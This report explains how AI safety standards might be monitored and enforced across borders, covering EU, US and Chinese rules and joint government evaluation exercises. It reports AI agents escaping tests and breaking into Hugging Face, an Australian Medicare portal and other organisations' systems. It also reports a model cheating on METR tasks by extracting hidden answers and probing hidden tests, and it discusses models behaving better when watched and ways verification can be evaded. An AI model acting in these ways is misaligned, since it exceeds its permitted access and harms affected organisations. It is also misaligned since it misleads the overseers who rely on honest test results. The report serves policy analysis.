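# Can AI safety standards be enforced across countries? What compliance monitoring would require

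## What does it mean to enforce an AI safety standard across countries?

An AI safety standard is a rule about how a developer builds, tests, secures or releases an AI system. Some standards are law, and others are promises companies make voluntarily. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are based in a few countries, but people use those systems almost everywhere. Governments have therefore started to consider whether they could check on developers abroad and act against those that break agreed rules.

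Enforcing a safety standard is separate from checking whether it is being followed. Suppose several governments agree that a developer may not release a model above a stated danger level until an outside body has tested it. Compliance monitoring is the routine collection of evidence about whether a developer is following the rule, such as a log of which models its data centres are running. In verification, one party uses this evidence to satisfy itself that another party is following the rule. Enforcement is what governments do to a company or state that has broken the rule, such as fining the company or stopping chip sales to the state.

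The vocabulary comes mostly from arms control. In *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), monitoring supplies information and verification includes the judgement someone makes from it. The handbook adds that verification cannot substitute for enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps the two separate. Its inspectors look for violations, but the agency mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves the penalties to states, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. Usage varies, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts reporting and monitoring as parts of verification. Researchers call the party that must show it complies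 the "prover" and the party that checks it the "verifier". The prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory.

### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions about science and carry out tasks on a computer. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training, in which chips process huge quantities of text and other data while a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model, such as when it answers a user's question. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the specialised chips and the calculations done on them.

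In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that creating the largest models required tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying a model is much cheaper, because anyone who obtains the weights has the model. The same researchers estimated that a person could modify an openly published model and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars, using consumer hardware.

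A model's weights are a file, which makes them harder to control than a machine. Arms inspectors can put a seal on equipment and check on the next visit whether anyone has moved or tampered with it. But a thief can copy weights without moving the original file, so an intact seal on a server is no evidence that nobody else has the model. A developer can also retrain a model slightly after a test, so that the test report no longer describes the model customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests combining strong security, to keep weights from leaving a data centre, with close monitoring of the data centre itself. This helps only while no copy exists outside the data centre.

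Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects, so much of the research on international verification concentrates on hardware. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes inspectors who would visit data centres to count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras.

### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell it over the internet to customers in a third. Some countries' laws already bind foreign developers that sell there, but the customers' government has no inspectors where the company trained the model. It can ban the product at home, but people elsewhere will go on using it.

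Harm also crosses borders. Most technologies have local effects, but Harack and colleagues expect that AI could do global damage, because it interacts with worldwide digital infrastructure and because people are giving some systems more autonomy. A country that strictly enforced the example rule could still suffer a cyberattack prepared with an untested foreign model.

Governments may also refuse to restrain their AI developers if rival states do not do the same. Baker and colleagues argue that a state that makes only its own developers take care weakens its AI industry and still faces the same hazards from other states' systems. They saw signs of this in 2025, when legislators in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player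 gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Players can keep cooperating if they expect to meet many times, can detect cheating and can punish it in later rounds. By this reasoning, states need both verification to detect cheating and enforcement to punish it.

As an exception, Scher and Thiergart allow that the US government could control frontier AI development through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead. That condition is hard to meet, and it would fail once a developer elsewhere caught up or stole the weights. In the meantime, every other country would depend on American rules.

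### From rule to response

Enforcing the example rule takes six steps: a measurable rule, a declaration by the developer, access for the checker, a test, a judgement and a response.

The drafters of a safety standard have to replace "danger", which can't be measured directly, with something a checker can measure. Baker and colleagues consider a rule checkable when its drafters can express it in measurable properties of models, data and code. The stated danger level might become an amount of training compute, or a score on a preliminary test of how much the model helps with weapons. The drafters must also define "release", since a company might publish the weights, open a website to the public or give the model only to its own staff. If they leave these terms vague, a developer and a checker acting in good faith can still disagree about whether the developer broke the rule.

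How hard a rule is to check depends on its form. UNIDIR observes that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because under a ban the existence of the forbidden item is itself a violation. The example rule sets a condition on release, so finding the model in use isn't enough to show whether the developer complied. The checker must also establish whether the model was tested first and whether the test covered the same version. A rule that is easy to measure can also miss the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even with proof that a model scored below some threshold, someone must show separately that the threshold is related to the risk.

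The developer then submits a declaration reporting that the model exists, how it trained the model and when it plans to release it. The checker can compare these claims with other evidence. Without them, the checker would have to search for every model in the world. But a declaration covers only what the developer chose to mention, so Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer claims. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

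Access determines how much of the declaration the checker can confirm. Developers today generally give evaluators only black-box access, according to Harack (2026) in *AI Verification*. Evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, but cannot inspect the weights, the training data or the algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe several limits of testing a public product this way. It misses models that a company or government uses privately. A dishonest developer may recognise the tester and make the model behave better during the test. The answers also don't reveal a model's history, such as whether someone trained its protections away. With no access at all, the checker has only the developer's word. An agreement can deter refusals of access by treating them as violations in themselves, and nuclear inspectors already tend to treat a refusal as a sign of a violation.

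Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing a model: confirming that the evaluators have the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluation effective. The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluators may want to protect their questions, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them. Without a test, the parties may have an accurate inventory of models but not know which ones are dangerous. A weak test is arguably worse, since it could officially certify a dangerous model as safe. Scher and Thiergart considered the science of evaluation to be in its early stages in 2024, and warned that evaluators might be unable to measure many important properties of a model even if engineers solved the problems of security and identity.

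Enforcing an AI safety standard requires someone to judge the scores and records that tests produce. The standard might require only that a test take place. Baker and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which a developer whose test results indicate unmanageable risk must reduce that risk, and show through further tests that it has done so, before wide release. Either way, an authority must decide whether an ambiguous score counts as a failure and whether a late or incomplete test counts as a breach. If governments have not agreed who decides, each can interpret the same result as it prefers. Experience with American, Soviet and Russian arms control suggests that technical skill will not settle disputes over compliance. According to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), the main factor in resolving them is the parties' commitment to arms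 control as a way of protecting their own security.

The last step is responding to a violation. A government might block the release, fine the developer or impose sanctions on the state that protected it. Whether any of these would outweigh the gain from cheating is a separate question, but without a response, the earlier steps only document the violation. UNIDIR similarly notes that verification does little to deter a party that does not mind being caught. Some technical proposals would combine checking with enforcement. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would block forbidden work, though they advise caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

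Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest point in the system. Suppose inspectors would catch a falsified test nine times in ten but an undeclared model only one time in ten. A cheating developer would hide the model, and its chance of being caught would be one in ten, however good the tests were. Baker and colleagues judge the parts of a verification system this way, but add that the party being checked might also combine several small violations.

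### Who checks whom

International enforcement can mean a regulator checking a foreign company that sells in its market, allied governments relying on each other's tests, or rival states checking each other. Discussions often mix these up, but they require different strengths of evidence. A regulator needs the least, allies need stronger evidence, and rivals need the strongest.

A foreign company wants to keep its customers, and a dissatisfied regulator can demand documents or bar it from the market. The secrets at stake are commercial. Under the example rule, a declaration, a report from an outside tester and some access to the model could be enough to let a release go ahead, because the regulator can request more evidence if doubts arise. For examining commercial models more deeply, Harack thinks confidential computing, a set of chip features that keeps data hidden during processing, is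 probably good enough already.

Allied governments might accept each other's tests so that a developer need not repeat them in every country. The government that accepts a result did not watch the test and may have no power over the developer, so it would want to see the methods, the detailed results, and some proof that the tested model is the one on sale. It has less reason to suspect its ally of lying, and UNIDIR notes that parties on good terms settle for much less stringent verification. The accepting government would therefore probably need only modestly more evidence than a domestic regulator does.

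Enforcement between rival states has to account for deliberate cheating. Scher and Thiergart use the example of the United States and China verifying a bilateral agreement, and assume that well-resourced governments will try to defeat the checks. Harack and colleagues also plan for a state that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. The verifier has to allow for forged declarations, substituted models and secret data centres, while the inspected state has to allow for inspectors who are spies. According to UNIDIR, hostile parties often want a high level of verifiability but as little intrusion as possible into their own military affairs. Even a small or accidental breach may look threatening to them. Harack and colleagues would not rely on current forms of confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break them. A successful trial with a cooperative company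 is therefore weak evidence that the same method would satisfy two rival powers.

UNIDIR's test for arms control is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. The test does not require complete certainty, which no agreement offers. For AI, the timing may be harder to achieve than the detection. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but once someone has published the weights, penalties cannot recover the copies that others have downloaded.

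## Which safety rules bind developers now, and how far do they reach abroad?

As of December 2026, a frontier model developer may have to follow safety rules in several countries at once. The European Union's AI Act probably gives a regulator the strongest powers over foreign developers. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market and allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to that model. China inspects generative AI services offered to its public. American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Regulators influence foreign companies mainly because those companies want to sell in the regulators' markets. None of these laws gives officials a right to enter a data centre in another country.

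### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's rules for frontier developers apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks. All providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Under Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduced, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

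These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a model there. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of openly released models need no representative unless their models carry systemic risk. The arrangement gives the Commission someone inside the EU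 to hold to account, but the representative keeps only documentation, and the model's weights can stay outside the EU.

The Commission can then request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, which mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further: the Commission may ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can demand every level of access that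 the provider's own employees have. On paper, this is white-box access, in which evaluators can examine the weights and all the model's internal activity.

The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logs that would record the tests, which helps keep the test questions secret from the provider. Outside experts may run the evaluation, but the Commission must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions entering a company's premises. If a provider connected the evaluators to a different model from the one on sale, the evaluators would need other evidence to detect the substitution.

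Article 93 allows the Commission to request corrective measures and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can directly request compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives, but the article does not list Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding.

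Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for breaking the Act's substantive rules, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. It can fine a provider for refusing access without proving that the model is dangerous. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

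### How the Commission has used these powers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) says the Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported them on 26 August. The requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

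Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Much of the first enforcement effort therefore concerned a duty that anyone can easily check by looking for a published summary.

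The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

The Commission then turned to several security incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

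On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give a full picture. She told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

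*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman threatened stronger action on 11 September, saying it could recall models in extreme cases. But in late November the Commission was still gathering information, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. An AI Office of about 125 people would have to do much of this work.

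It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. They happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that four members of the European Parliament, including one of the Act's lead negotiators, argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) reports a broader interpretation from a Commission official, who told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

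The text gives the broader interpretation some support, since the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent attacking a live company is hard to describe as a contained experiment. But its developer did not intend a real-world test, and a court might decide that the exemption still applies. The Commission could then question the developer about the models it sells in Europe, but would have a much weaker claim to answers about the model that escaped.

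### American state laws and the White House Accord

Donald Trump opposes regulating the AI industry, so the binding American safety rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law gives state officials no power to test a model.

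New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028, which would be the first routine checks of developers' claims required by any of the three states. Until then, a foreign government can read the published frameworks but has little evidence that the companies follow them.

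On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle see more than any state official can under the Californian law. But the accord is voluntary, and neither the American government nor a foreign one can enforce it in court.

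### China's filing and inspection rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. During an inspection, the company must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and must give the inspectors technical help. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

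Chinese officials can therefore look further into a service than Californian officials can. But the accompanying security standard concentrates on forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack. The measures also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China.

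| Rules | Who is covered | What they must show | To whom | Do outsiders get access? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Documentation, training-data summary; for systemic risk, also evaluations and incident reports | AI Office | Yes, on request: up to weights and employee-level access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
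| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Safety framework, release reports, critical incidents | The public and the state emergency services office | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
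| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | Auditors | Through the audits | Set by state law |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, board oversight | External auditor and the company's board | Through the auditor | None |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI services for the mainland public | Security assessment, algorithm filing, explanations of data and methods | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Yes, for Chinese inspectors | Warnings, suspension, blocking; fines under other laws |

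### What stops a regulator at the border

A state can pass a law that applies to foreign companies, but it can't send officials to enforce it in another state without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The European Commission can fine an American developer for refusing access to a model, but it can't search the developer's offices in San Francisco.

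A mutual-assistance agreement, in which regulators gather evidence for each other, could remove this obstacle. An American regulator might inspect a data centre at Europe's request, or let European officials attend the inspection, but it would need the legal power to inspect. Under SB 53, California's officials can collect reports from a developer but can't examine its models, so they could give European regulators little help.

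Laws on data and state secrets can prevent a company from answering foreign regulators even when it wants to. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that received an EU demand for such data might be unable to obey both EU and Chinese law. An assistance agreement could name an authority to approve routine transfers quickly, but it would probably do little for state secrets, because governments usually keep the right to refuse help that would harm their security. Information about a model adapted for military use would be especially hard to obtain.

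American export controls have already delayed European testing of an AI model. The US government restricted the foreign release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. The EU's cybersecurity agency got permission to test it only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). The US government had dropped the restrictions by the time Anthropic appeared before a parliamentary committee on 14 July, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* (2026). An EU official told AFP, whose report Boursorama carried, that the problem could arise again.

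IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (2026) reports that the Commission had promised to secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect in August. Those powers bind Anthropic but do not release it from an American order. The United States could agree in advance to exempt named foreign evaluators from its controls. Any agreement would have to state this exemption explicitly, since a general promise of assistance between regulators would not override an export ban.

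Trade secrets are a smaller legal problem, because a company is generally free to disclose its own. It worries instead that an evaluator will leak them to a competitor. The European Commission requires its outside experts to maintain confidentiality and security, and lets only named lawyers and technical advisers see other companies' unredacted files. An agreement could extend similar duties to foreign regulators and set penalties for leaks. Companies may still doubt that these rules would protect model weights, because penalizing a leak would not make the weights secret again.

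Models that a company uses only internally are harder to cover, because the AI Act's coverage depends largely on a model reaching the market. A recital in the Act (excerpted by Mishcon de Reya) exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes and doesn't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties, but excludes models used solely for research and development before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, considers it uncertain how far the Act covers general-purpose models deployed inside a company. Mutual assistance can't solve this, because regulators can't help each other enforce a duty that neither country's law contains. California's SB 53, however, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California could share those summaries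 if its law and an agreement allowed it.

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's inspections. This avoids most of the obstacles to entry, data transfer and export, because foreign officials don't need to enter the country and the model weights don't need to leave it. The EU and the United States already recognise each other's inspections of factories that make medicines. But mutual recognition depends on both sides having comparable rules and inspectors, and the United States has no federal inspections of frontier models for the EU to recognise. Illinois's audits might give the EU something to recognise from 2028, if the auditors examine the same risks as the AI Office and have enough access to find them.

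### The Australian Medicare portal

Governments outside the main AI-producing countries depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. In one incident, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists the portal among the company's agent incidents, and Punto Informatico also counts Australian sites among the targets.

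Unless Australia's own security staff noticed the intrusion, the Australian government would learn of it only if OpenAI discovered what its agent had done and then reported it to them. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to inform the foreign government whose system its agent entered. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to European authorities. SB 53 requires reports to Californian authorities, and it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also qualify.

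Australia's disclosure rules don't fill the gap well. Under the Privacy Act 1988, the organisation that holds personal information must assess a suspected breach and notify the people affected if serious harm is likely. If the agent reached patients' records, the Australian agency running the portal would be the first to have that duty, but it could act only once it knew about the access. OpenAI might also have duties if the agent copied records onto the company's systems.

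Once the Australian government knew about an incident, it could demand some evidence. The privacy regulator can require documents from a foreign company that does business in Australia. Police could investigate unauthorised access to a computer and ask American authorities to help obtain records. Prosecution would be difficult because the offence generally requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and an AI agent may have acted against its developer's instructions.

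These powers cover what happened to the data, but they would not let Australian officials examine the model, repeat the test that led to the incident, or order OpenAI to change its training in the United States. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and did not create powers like those in Article 92. The Australian government could stop buying OpenAI's products or threaten the company's access to the Australian market, but it would need OpenAI's cooperation or help from a government with stronger powers to learn why the agent entered the portal. An agreement could at least require developers to notify an affected government directly, with a deadline that starts when they discover the incident. This would not require inspections abroad, but it would depend on developers noticing what their agents had done.

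## Would evaluators in different countries reach the same verdict?

Mutual recognition works only if evaluators in both countries would usually reach the same verdict on the same model. Suppose a European evaluator judged a model too dangerous to release and an American one judged it safe. The developer would cite the American result in court, and the American government would have a reason to defend the developer. Other developers would take their models to the country with the most lenient tests. Honest disagreement also makes cheating harder to detect, because a government can't easily tell a falsified result from one produced with different test settings.

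How often evaluators agree depends partly on what the rule covers. A process rule requires a developer to take a step, such as arranging an outside test before release, as in the earlier example. An evaluator can check compliance by comparing dates, contracts and test records.

A capability rule limits what a model can do, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. Checking compliance takes an experiment, such as having the model try to break into a test network. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time.

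A behaviour rule covers what a model does when it could act otherwise, such as whether it refuses to help with fraud. Evaluators must decide which situations to test, what counts as a lapse and how many lapses to tolerate, and their decisions can vary by country. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, notes that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another.

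### What happened when governments tested the same models

The best evidence on agreement comes from a network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

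The network has published three joint exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists their places and dates. The institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods, so they paid less attention to how safe the models were.

| Exercise | Participants | Models tested | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Fourteen for the multilingual questions |
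| Paris, February 2025 | Nine members, with American input on the hacking tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to bypass safeguards; hacking | Ten |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Nine members, without the US | Two unnamed models in each part | Agents facing fraud and data leaks; hacking | Nine for fraud and leaks |

In the San Francisco exercise, teams got different scores even on school mathematics problems with exact answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore first measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers and how long they allowed responses to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

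The reading test produced a wider gap, which came from the teams' deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. The British team gave it basic instructions and no worked examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining the instructions and got 82.7. If a safety standard had set a limit of 80, only the American institute would have reported a violation.

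Grading behaviour led to more disagreement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers in the Paris exercise found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes also had a third language model grade the answers, and it disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The grading model accepted the answer because it included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

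National law also affected the grading. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright. The Canadian reviewers objected that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The same answer could therefore break a behaviour rule in one country and be harmless in another.

The Vancouver exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed 33% to 57% of the fraud and data-leak tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly, so the scores reflect both safety and competence. One automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each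 other too. One borderline question was whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

Scoring the hacking tests required less judgment, because the agent had to find a hidden string of text. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models ten attempts at each task. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set of tasks by about 39% but made little difference to the other's. On about half of those tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A capability rule would therefore have to specify whether one success in ten is enough. For hacking it probably should be, since an attacker can usually try again.

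Faulty tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. One task named the wrong file, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

Evaluators seem able to agree when the test questions have exact answers and they share their code. Preparation also helps. For the Paris hacking tests, the institutes agreed on instructions in advance, which sped up the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But these evaluators were cooperating and could inspect each other's logs when their scores differed, so the exercises are weak evidence that American and Chinese evaluators could settle a disagreement if each suspected the other of lying.

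### The network's first guidance

The network published its first best-practice guidance when members met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software grades, often with another language model as the judge. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. They may vary the instructions to find out the most a model can do. Two institutes could both follow this advice and still get different scores on the reading test.

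Much of the guidance would help evaluators find the cause of a disagreement. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the settings, the code version and the company running the model. They should also refine their instructions on one set of questions and calculate the final score on a separate set, which is typically 20% to 30% of all the questions.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, in case a technical fault has weakened the model. This would be risky in enforcement because a dishonest developer could publish low scores and supply a deliberately weakened model, and the comparison would not detect this.

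The guidance is voluntary and leaves out several kinds of test that a safety standard might need, including attacks on a model's safeguards and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who followed every recommendation could still disagree about whether a score made a model too dangerous to release.

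Members had already listed some unresolved questions after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The questions in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, include whether every test needs a theory of how the measured trait could cause harm, and which tests to run when money is short. Members also hadn't settled how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete product as well as the model inside it.

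UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the papers that several institutes wrote in response. The French institute would first ask which results could change a decision. Singapore's would test complete products in realistic conditions. Canada's wants evaluators to disclose their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Withholding the questions protects the public, but another country can't repeat the test without them, so governments would need a secure way to share them. The network plans to focus on AI agents next.

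### One set of test runs, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating differently. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical safety standard that bans releasing any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

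| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

Scoring the same runs differently could change whether the developer may release the model. The verdict would also depend on who had the burden of proof, because both published intervals include the 24-hour limit. The model would fail even with the 11.3-hour estimate if the developer had to show that the whole interval was below the limit, and it would pass even with the 71-hour estimate if the regulator had to show that the whole interval was above it.

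How evaluators should treat cheating depends on the danger the rule addresses. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can finish a long software project. But if governments are worried about hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is relevant evidence. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators might also observe different amounts of cheating.

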